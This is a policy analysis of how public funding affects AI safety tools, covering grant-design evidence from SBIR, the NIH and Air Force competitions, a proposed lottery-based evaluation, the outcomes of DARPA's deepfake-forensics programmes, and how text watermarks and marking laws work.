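*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) applied the method to the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives small companies a first grant to test an idea and a larger second one to develop it. The study used the Department of Energy's rankings of applicants from 1995 to 2013 (Howell, 2019). A first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). Patents and revenue rose too. With grants of about $150,000, an increase of nine percentage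 points means the department spent about $1.7 million for each additional company that raised venture capital.

One possible explanation is that investors treated the grant as a government seal of approval. Howell thought this unlikely, and Santoleri and co-authors tested it using a European Union scheme for small companies. Companies that received a quality stamp but no money did not improve their performance. A funder that runs out of money therefore shouldn't expect much from commending the proposals it can't fund. Grants probably help by paying for a prototype that investors can judge.

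The larger second grants did much less. Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that they led to a small rise in citation-weighted patents but had no other measurable effect. Almost 40% of the companies that won a first grant didn't apply for a second, and she found signs that those that did apply were weaker.

Howell's result counts against the complaint that AISI's systemic grants never had their larger second phase. If a £200,000 grant produces a detector that banks want, investors may pay for the rest of the work, and a second grant would go mostly to teams that investors had turned down. But investors may turn down a good team building a tool for victims of fake sexual images because the victims won't pay. The result is a reason for a funder to check whether private money is available before offering a second grant, but it is weaker evidence about tools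 that have no market.

### The price of a change of topic

The companies Howell studied mostly got further with ideas they already had. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied whether money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can move scientists to a different subject. Besides funding scientists' own ideas, the NIH sets aside about $2–3 million at a time for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children.

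Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. So the money changed what scientists worked on, but most of them seem to have returned to their earlier topics once it ran out.

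Myers then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money it would take to change their research. If a scientist passes over a $3 million funding call slightly outside her field and applies for a smaller one within it, her choice shows how much she dislikes switching. From many such choices, he estimated that scientists would need about $4 million in expected funding before changing their research by 30%, measured by the similarity of the new project to their earlier work. That is more than the NIH pays under any of its common types of grant. Because the $4 million is an expected amount, a scientist who thinks she may not win would presumably need an even larger grant on offer.

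The similarity of a topic to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the sum on offer. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity is about 100 times as large as that of being at the 80th percentile. A funder can therefore attract researchers from closely related fields with little money. To develop a detector of cloned voices, it would do better to approach people who already work on speech recognition than to offer a large sum to specialists in computer vision.

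However, the researchers who need the least persuading are also the most likely to have done similar work without the funding, which reduces its additionality. A laboratory that already studies fake audio will accept money for a voice detector, but the funder may get little beyond what the laboratory already planned to do. Researchers in adjacent fields are probably the best target, because they have useful skills but no plans to build the tool.

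Targeted calls can be worth the money even when switching costs are high. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concluded that the higher productivity of scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than offset the extra cost. He knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. The Alignment Project's research sponsors offer a little help with such a change, and for a newcomer to the field that help may be worth more than another £50,000.

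Papers on the right subject are only a first step toward practical use. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) examined whether drug and biotechnology companies built on NIH-funded research. They used quirks in the agency's review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. In this working paper, an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 additional private patents. The journal version, by Azoulay, Li and colleagues (2018), has the same title.

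Unlike a paper, a company's patent shows that somebody outside the laboratory found the research worth building on, but it doesn't show that any patient received a drug. Patents would be a poor measure for safety tools because several funders require open code. A closer equivalent would be to trace grants to the software that companies and public bodies run, but that would require data beyond publications.

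### Open calls and tightly specified ones

The most useful study for a funder writing a call for tools is *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), which compares two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran at the same time. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for a specific product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

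The Air Force used the same review process for both. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, proposals were ranked by total score, and the budget determined how far down the ranking awards went. The main comparison covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won a grant from the small-business programme before.

| Effect of winning | Open competition | Conventional competition |
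|---|---|---|
| Later defence contract outside the grant programme | up 11.4 percentage points | no positive effect |
| Later venture capital | up 12 points | no positive effect |
| Any later patent | up 8.9 points | no positive effect |
| Further grants from the small-business programme | no effect | more likely |
| Typical first grant | $50,000 for 3 months | $150,000 for 9 months |

The first row is the closest measure of adoption, because the military can use technology from the programme only if it signs a separate contract. The gain was 69% of the average for the whole sample, and it came from grants a third the size of the conventional ones. The Air Force paid about $440,000 in first grants for each additional company that got a later contract. Winners of conventional competitions mainly became better at winning more grants. This pattern is so familiar that American officials call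 such companies "SBIR mills", after the programme's initials.

Howell and colleagues found no sign of cheating around the cutoff. Companies did not bunch just above it, and winners and losers near it were similar on 11 characteristics measured beforehand. A single evaluator could hardly have arranged the results, because 81% of applicants either lost despite beating some winner on at least one of the three sub-scores or won despite falling below some loser on at least one.

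Differences between the applicants don't seem to explain the result. Companies that entered the open competitions were more likely to be in places like Silicon Valley and to have had venture capital already. But openness also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and winning a conventional competition led to more patents when its topic was less specific.

However, the researchers tracked companies, not technologies, so a company might have won its later contract for a different product. The defence department also buys far more than most customers, so a company that wins a small Air Force grant can hope for a much larger order. One winner, Aevum, received $50,000 in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. AISI has no comparable purchasing budget, so companies would find the same open call less attractive if it came from AISI.

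The Air Force result seems to conflict with the evidence from the NIH, where money targeted at a disease did produce research on it. Part of the difference is that the NIH named a disease and let scientists choose how to study it, while the Air Force often named the product. The Department of Energy's topics were also more open than the Air Force's conventional ones, which may help explain why the department's first grants worked. About half of its 2019 winners were also newcomers who had won nothing in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Department of Defense.

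For safety tools, this suggests that a funder should describe the user's problem and let applicants choose the method. It could ask for anything that helps a police laboratory decide whether a recording is genuine, instead of asking for a neural network that analyses sound frequencies. The open competitions also required companies to work with a potential Air Force buyer to show that their idea was feasible. A funder that copied the openness without this requirement might get interesting proposals without likely users.

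Open calls may not attract good proposals for public-interest tools that few companies are already building. In its open calls, the Air Force encouraged companies to adapt something they were already developing for private customers. Many companies have a fraud detector they could adapt, but far fewer have a tool for removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model. If an open call gets no good proposals for such a tool, the funder has to name the problem itself and accept the higher price Myers found.

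### What is different about AI safety

None of these studies covers AI safety grants, so a funder has to judge how far the results apply. Switching may well cost less in AI. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may need new equipment, animals and patients, whereas a machine learning researcher can often reuse the same computers and much of the same code. Someone who has spent years on image compression already knows a good deal about what destroys a watermark. Myers's $4 million is therefore probably too high for AI. But AISI's systemic grants only went up to £200,000, so the true figure would have to be many times lower for a grant of that size to pay for a similar change.

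Company salaries can draw researchers away from grant-funded work. A researcher who can build a good watermark can also work for an AI company, and a university salary paid from a grant may not match company pay. In that case, the grant goes to people who would have stayed in universities anyway. A grant that does persuade someone to turn down a company job could have a large effect even if the person's topic never changes, but a study that measured only changes of topic would miss it.

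Access to computing power also affects what researchers work on. A team with £200,000 has to pay its staff first, so it will tend to test its unlearning method on small models, whatever the call for proposals asks for. If the method fails on large models, the funder has steered the team to the right subject without getting a useful result. Providing part of the grant as computing time would help more than raising its cash value, at least for teams that are limited by the size of model they can test.

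Access to companies' models is harder to buy. Suppose a funder supports 20 teams working on training-data attribution and rejects 20 equally good ones, and none of the 40 can examine a leading company's model. After three years, no team in either group has a tool that works on such a model. An evaluator would find no effect and might conclude that grants don't help, even though they could have helped a great deal if the teams had had access. A funder should secure that access before drawing conclusions from such a result.

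Howell found that first grants helped most when companies were short of money. A grant to a voice-analysis company such as Modulate, which investors already finance, is therefore unlikely to produce much work that wouldn't have happened anyway. A grant to a two-person team with a promising detector and no investors is more likely to do so.

The effect Myers found fades after four or five years, which may also matter less here. A voice detector can go out of date within months, so four years of attention would cover several generations of cloning models. But somebody has to keep updating the detector, and if the researchers who built it went back to their old subjects, its users would be worse off than the readers of a paper would be.

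### An evaluation that a funder could run

A funder could find out what its own grants achieve, without spending much more than it does now, by awarding some of them by lottery. AISI's Challenge Fund has a budget of £5 million, which would cover 100 grants of £50,000. Each grant would be about enough to turn a research script into software that others can install, or to run a short trial with a user. If 400 teams applied, reviewers would rank them all and the funder would support the top 70. It would award the remaining 30 grants by lottery among the teams ranked 71st to 130th, whose scores would differ very little.

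The lottery makes funded and unfunded teams easier to compare. Without it, the funder could compare the 30 teams just above the line with the 30 just below, but it would have to adjust for the remaining differences in score, which requires a larger sample. If ministers or trustees refuse to use a lottery, the funder can still make this comparison, provided the scores decide which teams get funded.

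AISI hasn't applied a strict cutoff, because its panels' scores don't bind the funders. An evaluator can still estimate the effect of a grant by dividing the jump in results at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of funding. If the share of teams that find an outside user rises by 15 percentage points at the cutoff, and the chance of a grant rises by 60 points, the estimated effect is 15 ÷ 0.6, or 25 percentage points. This only works if somebody records the cutoff and which funding decisions were exceptions to it.

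The funder also has to keep every score and every rejected application. Howell and colleagues lacked several years of Air Force evaluations because someone accidentally destroyed the records in 2016. On the application form, the funder should ask every team to agree to be contacted later if rejected, and to say what it will do without the grant. The answers won't be reliable, but they will show which teams already planned to build the tool.

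The funder should decide what to measure before it knows who has won grants. After a year, an engineer who doesn't know which teams were funded could try to install each tool on an ordinary computer, following only the published instructions. After two years, the funder could ask named outside users whether they had run the tool on their own material and whether they still did. A check after five years would show whether the researchers had gone back to their old subjects. Rejected teams have no reason to answer questions, so it would be worth paying them a few hundred pounds each for a reply.

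One round of the lottery would be too small. Suppose that 10% of the rejected teams find an outside user within two years and that a grant raises this to 30%. The evaluator would need about 60 teams in each group, or two rounds, to have a four in five chance of detecting that difference. AISI's systemic programme made only 20 grants, so even a comparison with 20 equally good rejected projects would probably have missed an effect of this size. This is another reason, besides Howell's results, to keep grants small, since a funder can then afford enough of them to learn whether they work.

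Two things could make the grants look less effective than they are. Rejected teams may get money from another funder, so the evaluation would measure only what this grant adds to other funding, though that is still what the funder needs to know when deciding whether to continue. Rejected teams may also use code that the winners published, which narrows the gap between the groups even though the public benefits. This is a real possibility, because Cohen (2026) reports evidence that American energy grants stimulated complementary innovation by other companies. The evaluator can ask rejected teams whose code they used.

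Tracking 120 teams would cost little compared with the grants. Britain also has a Metascience Unit, which studies how to fund research well. The government tripled the unit's funding to £49 million in the 2025 budget.

Other forms of funding are harder to evaluate this way. At ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, directors can pick projects that reviewers scored badly, so the scores predict funding less closely. A single large promise, such as donors' promise to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, has no losing applicants. An evaluator would have to compare those vaccines with ones that donors hadn't promised to buy, and the donors may have chosen pneumococcal vaccines because they were closer to success.

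## What came of the money spent on detecting deepfakes and tracing their source?

From 2016 to September 2024, DARPA funded two programmes to develop tools for detecting manipulated pictures and video. This is probably the longest publicly funded effort on any of the four kinds of tool. It produced a lot of research and some public code, but there seems to be no public record of an outside organisation using the tools routinely.

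### Two DARPA programmes

In 2015, checking a suspect photograph was slow work for an expert. DARPA wanted its first programme, Media Forensics (MediFor), to automate this work. The call for proposals, *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), described manipulators as having the advantage.

MediFor's researchers wrote a separate program for each type of clue that a picture had been altered. One might check whether the shadows are consistent with a single position of the sun, and another whether the file's metadata fits its contents. Each program gave the picture an integrity score, and a further program combined the scores into one, as MediFor's manager, Matt Turek, explained in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. Analysts could then look at the lowest-scoring pictures first.

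Sorting like this is useful even if the detector makes many mistakes. Suppose an agency collects 10,000 clips a day, 100 of them fake, and 70 of the fakes are among the 500 clips the detector ranks as most suspicious. Staff who watch only those 500 find 70% of the fakes by watching 5% of the clips. A court deciding whether one recording is genuine couldn't rely on the same detector, because 430 of those 500 clips are real.

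The researchers also modelled how well-known people, such as the president, move their heads and faces, so that software could compare a suspect video with the real person's usual movements. This method needs a lot of genuine footage, which exists for a president but not for most victims of fake sexual images.

DARPA spent $68 million on digital forensics over two years, according to Futurism, which cited the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation. Most of that presumably went through MediFor. Hany Farid, a forensics expert then at Dartmouth College, still expected the forgers to win.

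Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) followed in 2020. DARPA (2021) named 11 lead organisations. Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley, led the teams that wrote the algorithms, and Lockheed Martin was responsible for combining them into a prototype for analysts. Google, NVIDIA, New York University and others studied what forgers might do next. PAR Government Systems supplied the data and ran the tests, so the teams didn't design their own evaluations.

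Kitware's contract was worth $11.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kitware to develop new algorithms to help detect and defeat disinformation* (2020). In August 2024, a month before the programme ended, the Air Force's research laboratory placed a $19.3 million order with Lockheed Martin to finish the prototype, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024). Added to the earlier $68 million, these bring the total to about $99 million. The real total must be higher, because this figure leaves out most of the SemaFor contracts. Those contracts are hard to track; DARPA's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024), an award notice for one of them, appeared more than four years after the award.

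### Detection, attribution and characterisation

SemaFor had three tasks. An analyst who finds an online article about a violent protest, with photographs and a video, might want to know whether any of it was generated or altered (detection), whether it comes from the newspaper named on it (attribution), and whether the person who faked it meant harm (characterisation). Characterisation is probably the hardest to automate, because the same fake video of a minister's speech can be satire on one website and fraud on another.

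DARPA's *SemaFor* sets out the programme's main idea, which is to detect fakes by looking for errors of meaning. A forger with a little more data or computing power can often fool a detector that relies on statistical traces. But generators also made errors such as giving a face two different earrings, and the forger has to get every detail right because a single mistake can expose the fake.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a system runs 20 independent checks, and each catches 10% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures. The chances that at least one check raises an alarm are then

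$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{fake}) = 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\% \qquad P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{genuine}) = 1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Checking a photograph for more kinds of inconsistency catches more fakes, but it also flags more genuine photographs, because a real person may, for example, wear mismatched earrings. A system can reduce these false alarms by requiring two or three inconsistencies before it flags an image, but it will then miss forgeries with only one or two mistakes.

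The idea also depended on generators staying bad at such details. Turek said in 2021 that it was "currently" very difficult for them to make everything in a story consistent, and they have improved a great deal since.

### Why a detector fails on a new generator

Most detectors are classifiers trained on a collection of real and fake pictures, and that training doesn't force them to learn what all fakes have in common. If every fake in the collection comes from one generator that leaves a faint repeating pattern in the pixels, a classifier can get a nearly perfect score by looking only for that pattern. Another generator may not leave the pattern, and the classifier will then pass its fakes as real.

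A laboratory test won't reveal this if the test pictures come from the same generators as the training pictures. The share of fakes that a detector catches in practice is

$$a = (1-u)\,a_{\text{known}} + u\,a_{\text{new}}$$

where $u$ is the share of fakes from generators that were missing from its training, and $a_{\text{known}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the shares it catches from known and new generators. Take a detector that catches 95% of fakes from known generators and 60% from new ones (invented figures). When one fake in ten comes from a new generator, it catches about 92% of all fakes. When six in ten do, it catches 74%, though nobody has touched the detector.

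SemaFor's own tools have aged in this way. DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog* (2024), the public list of them, often gives the generators that a tool was built for. One image detector was trained on pictures from ProGAN, and another targets faces from StyleGAN2. A tool that traces images to their generators was trained on systems that predate diffusion models, the technique behind many of today's image generators. One text detector covers seven language models, the newest being GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT. The parameters of a tool that finds spliced pictures date from December 2020, but that tool may have aged less because splicing is an older technique.

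Researchers have ways to slow the decline. The ProGAN team altered its training images so that the classifier couldn't rely on the most fragile traces. The text detector can adapt to a new language model without examples labelled as human or machine-written. J-Guard, a detector of AI-written news, also uses features of journalistic style. Its developers report that deliberate attacks reduced its average performance by as little as 7%, but they tested it on models of ChatGPT's first generation, so the figure is little evidence of how it would perform on text from a model released this year.

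The StyleGAN2 face detector searches the faces StyleGAN2 could make for the one closest to the suspect picture. If the two are almost the same, StyleGAN2 probably made the suspect picture, and the user can compare them and judge the likeness. An examiner could explain that to a jury much more easily than a plain classifier's score of 0.93. But the method is specific to StyleGAN2, so a face made by another generator may have no close match and look genuine.

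Sensity, a detection company in Amsterdam, claims to avoid this weakness. Its software learns forensic features separately from the task of recognising particular generators, according to Biometric Update's *Sentity AI gets EIC funding for forensics-focused deepfake detection models*. The design is reasonable, but the claim comes from the company selling the product, and only a test on generators its engineers have never seen could confirm it.

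A newsroom choosing among DARPA's tools would need the same kind of test, because the catalogue doesn't give accuracy figures for any tool on fakes from current generators.

### Naming the source

One SemaFor tool is designed to identify which news site published a picture. Sites compress their pictures in distinctive ways, so the tool measures the compression settings and picks the best match from 30 sites. It always picks one of the 30, so it will attribute a picture from a forger's own website to one of them, perhaps a respectable newspaper. The tool is more useful for checking a claim about where a picture came from. If a picture carries one newspaper's logo but another site's compression settings, an analyst has a reason to look closer, though someone may simply have copied the picture and saved it again.

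Two of the audio tools avoid the forced choice. Each tests whether one particular voice-cloning program made a recording, and the result can be negative. A police laboratory would need a separate tool for every cloning program in circulation, and would have to add more as new programs appeared.

None of these tools identifies a person. Thousands of people may use the same voice-cloning program, so knowing which program made a recording narrows the search very little. Investigators can learn more from studying a whole campaign, because they can compare accounts, timing and targets. According to Biometric Update, the French agency Viginum concluded with high confidence in 2026 that the pro-Russian Matryoshka network was responsible for fake videos and counterfeit front pages aimed at French politicians. Governments want this kind of attribution, but software that examines one file at a time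 can supply only part of the evidence for it.

### Handing the tools over

In March 2024, six months before SemaFor ended, DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) reported that the agency's investments had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods". DARPA opened the catalogue of these to companies and researchers and started a series of public contests.

The catalogue lists 17 tools. Four are versions of the same audio detector, differing only in whether they split the recording into segments and how long the segments are. The source code for all four is "to be published soon". A detector of AI-written text is listed under images. DARPA's *What is Semantic Forensics?* promised continual updates, but in August 2026 the catalogue's last listed update was still 19 March 2024, five days after the announcement.

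Fourteen of the 17 entries list MIT or Apache licences, which let a company build the code into a product and sell it. But the company would have to retrain an old detector before customers would want it, so it might prefer to start from a newer paper.

The contests, called AI FORCE, set tasks in four-week increments, according to DARPA's *Challenge 1*. Contestants had to separate fully synthetic pictures from authentic ones, including those edited without AI. That is a good rule, since a detector that flagged every brightened photograph would be useless to a newspaper. *Challenge 3* covered attributing synthetic videos of talking heads, and *Challenge 4* covered detecting synthetic audio.

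DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) describes an agreement under which the Digital Safety Research Institute, which tests and evaluates products, took over AI FORCE. The institute is due to announce the results and award research grants at academic conferences. New tasks help researchers keep up with new generators. However, a grant awarded at a computer vision conference is likely to lead to another paper, and the agreement as announced does not make anyone responsible for keeping the catalogue's tools current.

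DARPA also looked for customers. In November 2024, two months after SemaFor ended, DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) presented a commercial case study on "semantic technologies for analyzing media". The slides don't name the programme, but DARPA uses that phrase for SemaFor. The team was holding workshops with a major news outlet and a company that works with Hollywood to find out what the technology might be good for.

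According to the same slides, the researchers DARPA funds care most about the technology, while investors look first at the team and the business model. This is a fair diagnosis of the problem, and DARPA's remedy is to place an entrepreneur in a research team for at least a year. For SemaFor, the best time to do that would have been around 2021, when the teams were still deciding what to build.

In May 2025 DARPA's Commercial Strategy Office hired Aptima, a Massachusetts company, to "explore commercial pathways" for the tools (Aptima, 2025). Aptima says it led SemaFor's testing and evaluation, work that DARPA had first given to PAR. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* adds that the company will look for markets and develop prototypes for use outside the military. The article mentions browser extensions, newsroom tools and links to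 YouTube and TikTok only as possibilities. Neither account gives the contract's value or names a product or customer, and no sale seems to have become public since.

Hiring Aptima makes sense because it tested the tools and knows which ones failed. But if it starts earning money from sales, someone else should test what it sells.

### How far the tools got

Most of the catalogue's tools have reached public code, one of the five stages of use. The audio detectors without code are still at the first stage, a paper. Biometric Update mentions tests in simulated information warfare, but these are not trials by an outside user on its own material.

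The prototype may have got further. In 2021, DARPA planned for Accenture's federal arm to assess whether it would work for the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that led American efforts against foreign disinformation. The Center, the only government user DARPA had named, closed in December 2024 when its legal authority ran out. DARPA said in 2025 that it was passing technology to the US government, but did not name the agencies. An intelligence agency that used the prototype would have good reason to keep that secret, so it may be in routine use, but outsiders can't count that as a result.

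Part of the threat has also moved to private channels that such a system can't monitor. SemaFor was for analysts who sort through large amounts of published media. In 2025 an impostor used an AI copy of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers through Signal, a private messaging app, in conversations no analyst was monitoring. A useful detector would have had to run on the ministers' phones, give an answer within seconds and almost never flag the real Rubio as a fake.

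### Britain, India and Europe

Britain's evaluation framework of February 2026 is for testing existing detectors. The exercise that preceded it included police and allied governments, some of the people who would have to use the winning products. DARPA, by contrast, was still running workshops with a news outlet after its programme had ended. No scores from the framework seem to be public yet. The most useful score for a buyer would be the share of fakes a detector catches, at a fixed rate of false alarms, when the fakes come from generators released after the detector's last update. A second test six months later would show how quickly that share falls. Vendors have little reason to publish either figure themselves.

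India's government supports 13 deepfake detection projects, according to Biometric Update's *India highlights deepfake detection projects as social media rules take effect*, and three of them came from the call for proposals that IndiaAI decided in October 2025. Saakshya, from the technical universities IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, uses several AI agents that look up outside information to assess a suspect file. This could help detect fakes from new generators, because a false claim about where a politician was on a given day is false whichever program made the video, but it can't help with a private recording that nobody has written about.

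AI Vishleshak has the clearest prospective user of the three, because Himachal Pradesh's forensic directorate is a partner. IIT Kharagpur's project aims to recognise cloned voices in real time. That would suit a bank or a phone company, but the government didn't name a user in its announcement. Real-time detection is harder than examining a stored file, because the software has to classify the voice from the first few seconds of a call, often over a poor line.

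India has also changed its rules for online platforms, which must now label AI-generated content and check what users declare about their uploads. Platforms need some kind of detector to check a declaration about an unmarked video, so the rule may increase demand for detectors more than the grants do. But large platforms will probably build their own or buy one from an established company.

In Europe, public money has gone to companies that already had something to sell. Biometric Update reports that the European Innovation Council chose identifAI for a project described in its list of winners as a "next generation synthetic media forensic detector and threat intelligence platform". Sensity won €4.9 million from the same scheme, including a €2.5 million grant, after raising $2.1 million from investors earlier that year. It plans to spend part of the grant on detection that runs in real time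 on limited hardware, and it is seeking customers among police forces, forensic laboratories and governments. The announcements don't name a customer for either company, but this is only weak evidence that they have none, since police forces often don't publicize what they use.

| Project | Public money announced | Outside user named | Stage on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemaFor's open tools | No separate figure | None | Public code for most of them |
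| SemaFor prototype | $19.3 million in the August 2024 order | Global Engagement Center, now closed | Unclear, perhaps a trial |
| Saakshya | None | None | Research |
| AI Vishleshak | None | Forensic directorate of Himachal Pradesh | Research, with the user as a partner |
| IIT Kharagpur's voice project | None | None | Research |
| identifAI | €2.5 million grant, possible investment of up to €10 million | None | Company product, customers not named |
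| Sensity | €4.9 million, including the grant | None | Company product, customers not named |

Governments are regular customers for deepfake detection, which Biometric Update reports they already use when people enrol in civil registers, receive identity documents or log in to public services. It is unclear how much of this technology came from publicly funded research. Detection is easier in identity checks because the agency can choose the app, check that a living person is in front of the camera, and ask anyone who fails to bring a passport to an office. A journalist with an anonymous clip can do none of this, and if the detector is wrong, the newspaper either prints a fake or drops a true story. A funder that wants to help journalists shouldn't assume that a detector that works for identity checks will also work for them.

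## Did public money or the law spread watermarking?

Watermarks avoid the main weakness of DARPA's deepfake detectors because developers add the signal deliberately, so it doesn't disappear when generators stop making mistakes. Watermarks have also spread much further. Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry its SynthID watermarks (gen-ai.news, 2026), and since August 2026 EU law has required AI companies to mark text as well as pictures. American public agencies helped pay for one of the first watermarks for chatbots, but they had little to do with the later spread of watermarking.

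### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add three steps before the pick. In the version with a secret key, they are:

1. The software combines the previous token with the key to produce a number.
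2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes with every token.
3. It adds a fixed amount, $\delta$, to the score of each green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by $e^{\delta}$.

Suppose the model has written "The minister's speech was", and "long" and "dull" are equally likely to come next. If only "dull" is green and $\delta$ is 2, the odds on "dull" become about 7.4 to 1, so the software picks it 88% of the time. But "Obama" is so likely after "Barack" that the nudge hardly matters.

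The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the two lists for each token in a passage, counts the green tokens and calculates

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $G$ is the number of green ones and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would give, and the bottom line is the usual size of chance variation. If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. The marked passages in the study averaged 159.5, which gives

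$$z = \frac{159.5 - 100}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 8.4$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted any score above 4 as a detection. At that threshold, the detector should wrongly flag about three in 100,000 unmarked passages. It found 98.4% of the marked ones.

Changing one word can spoil the count for two tokens, because each list depends on the previous token. If somebody replaces half the words at random, only about a quarter of the tokens are unchanged and still follow an unchanged token. The average score then falls from 8.4 to about 2.1, and the detector misses the passage.

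Newer methods avoid changing the model's overall preferences. In Claude, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the key replaces the random number that would have decided between two suitable words. OpenAI explains that textGrain uses its key to choose among several adjusted sets of probabilities, which average out to the original ones, and then picks a token at random using the chosen set. OpenAI wanted more control over how much answers to the same prompt vary. All these methods need text that could be worded in more than one way, so there is little room for a mark in a sum, which has one right answer, or in a line of code, which often has few alternatives.

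### Pictures and signed records

Pictures have more room for a watermark, because software can change many pixels slightly without anyone noticing. Provenance metadata instead records where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium. Under it, a camera or image generator writes the record, calculates a short fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check whether the picture or its record has been altered since. The record can also list which program edited a photograph and when. Google's Pixel 10 phone can sign pictures as it takes them, so a photographer can show that a surprising picture came from a camera.

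A forger can't rewrite a signed record without breaking the signature, but can still remove it with a screenshot.

### Who paid for the technology

The Maryland researchers' acknowledgements list the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), as well as Capital One, Amazon and Open Philanthropy. The list doesn't include amounts, so the public share of the funding is impossible to calculate, though most of the named grants were public.

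None of the programmes named seems to have been a call for watermarking research. DARPA's money came from GARD, a programme on protecting machine learning systems from deliberate deception. The agencies had funded a strong group in a related field, and the group turned to watermarks around the time ChatGPT appeared. This fits the evidence that researchers move easily to nearby topics. The group chose watermarking after it was funded, so the most successful publicly funded watermark paper is poor evidence that funders can pick the right tool in advance.

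The NSF's record of *A Watermark for Large Language Models* lists only one award, for TRAILS, an institute that studies trustworthy AI. An evaluator who relied on that record would credit the paper to TRAILS and overlook the six other organisations that supported it.

OpenAI was already working on the same idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who described the watermark in November 2022. The Maryland paper cites him. Anthropic traces its method to Aaronson's proposal and to SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 after testing it on part of the traffic to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Without the Maryland grants, companies would probably have had text watermarks at about the same time. Outsiders would have had less to test, though, without the code the Maryland team published.

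| Stage of use | Text watermarks | Who seems to have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The Maryland method (2023) and SynthID-Text (2024) | Mostly public agencies for Maryland, Google for SynthID-Text |
| Public code | The Maryland team's software | The same funders as its paper |
| Trial with outside users | Google's test on Gemini users | Google |
| Routine use | Marks in text from Claude and ChatGPT | Anthropic and OpenAI |
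| Measured reduction of harm | None known | Nobody |

Public money thus paid for perhaps half of the first two stages of text watermarking and almost nothing after them. Counting decades of earlier academic work on hiding signals in pictures, some of it publicly funded, would raise that share, but nobody seems to have traced how much of that work SynthID uses.

Companies also developed most of the C2PA standard. The coalition's founders in 2021 included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, which British households fund through a licence fee, so a little public money went into the standard too. The coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. That membership shows interest in the standard but is weak evidence of how many pictures carry a record.

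### What the law requires

The EU, California, China and India all have marking rules in force, but they cover different things.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Hidden mark in plain text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Providers mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise it. Users of AI label deepfakes | Yes |
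| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, with duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027 | Large providers put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a free checker | No |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Providers add visible labels and a record in the file's metadata. Platforms check for them | No, but a visible label |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Visible labels and metadata on synthetic audio and pictures. Large platforms check what users declare | No |

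The European amending law that gave existing systems an extra four months entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the duty began. According to Mondaq, the fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could therefore be fined up to €600 million for omitting a watermark that costs almost nothing to run.

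The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June to fill in the technical details. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply, while others must show compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations had signed by August.

The code asks for less than its first draft did. Plain text now needs only one layer of marking because it can't carry metadata, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. Forensic detection, the kind of tool DARPA's programmes developed, is optional because the code treats it as too immature to meet the Act's standards. Text shorter than 200 tokens is exempt. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), a co-chair of the drafting says watermarks harm quality only in very short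 texts.

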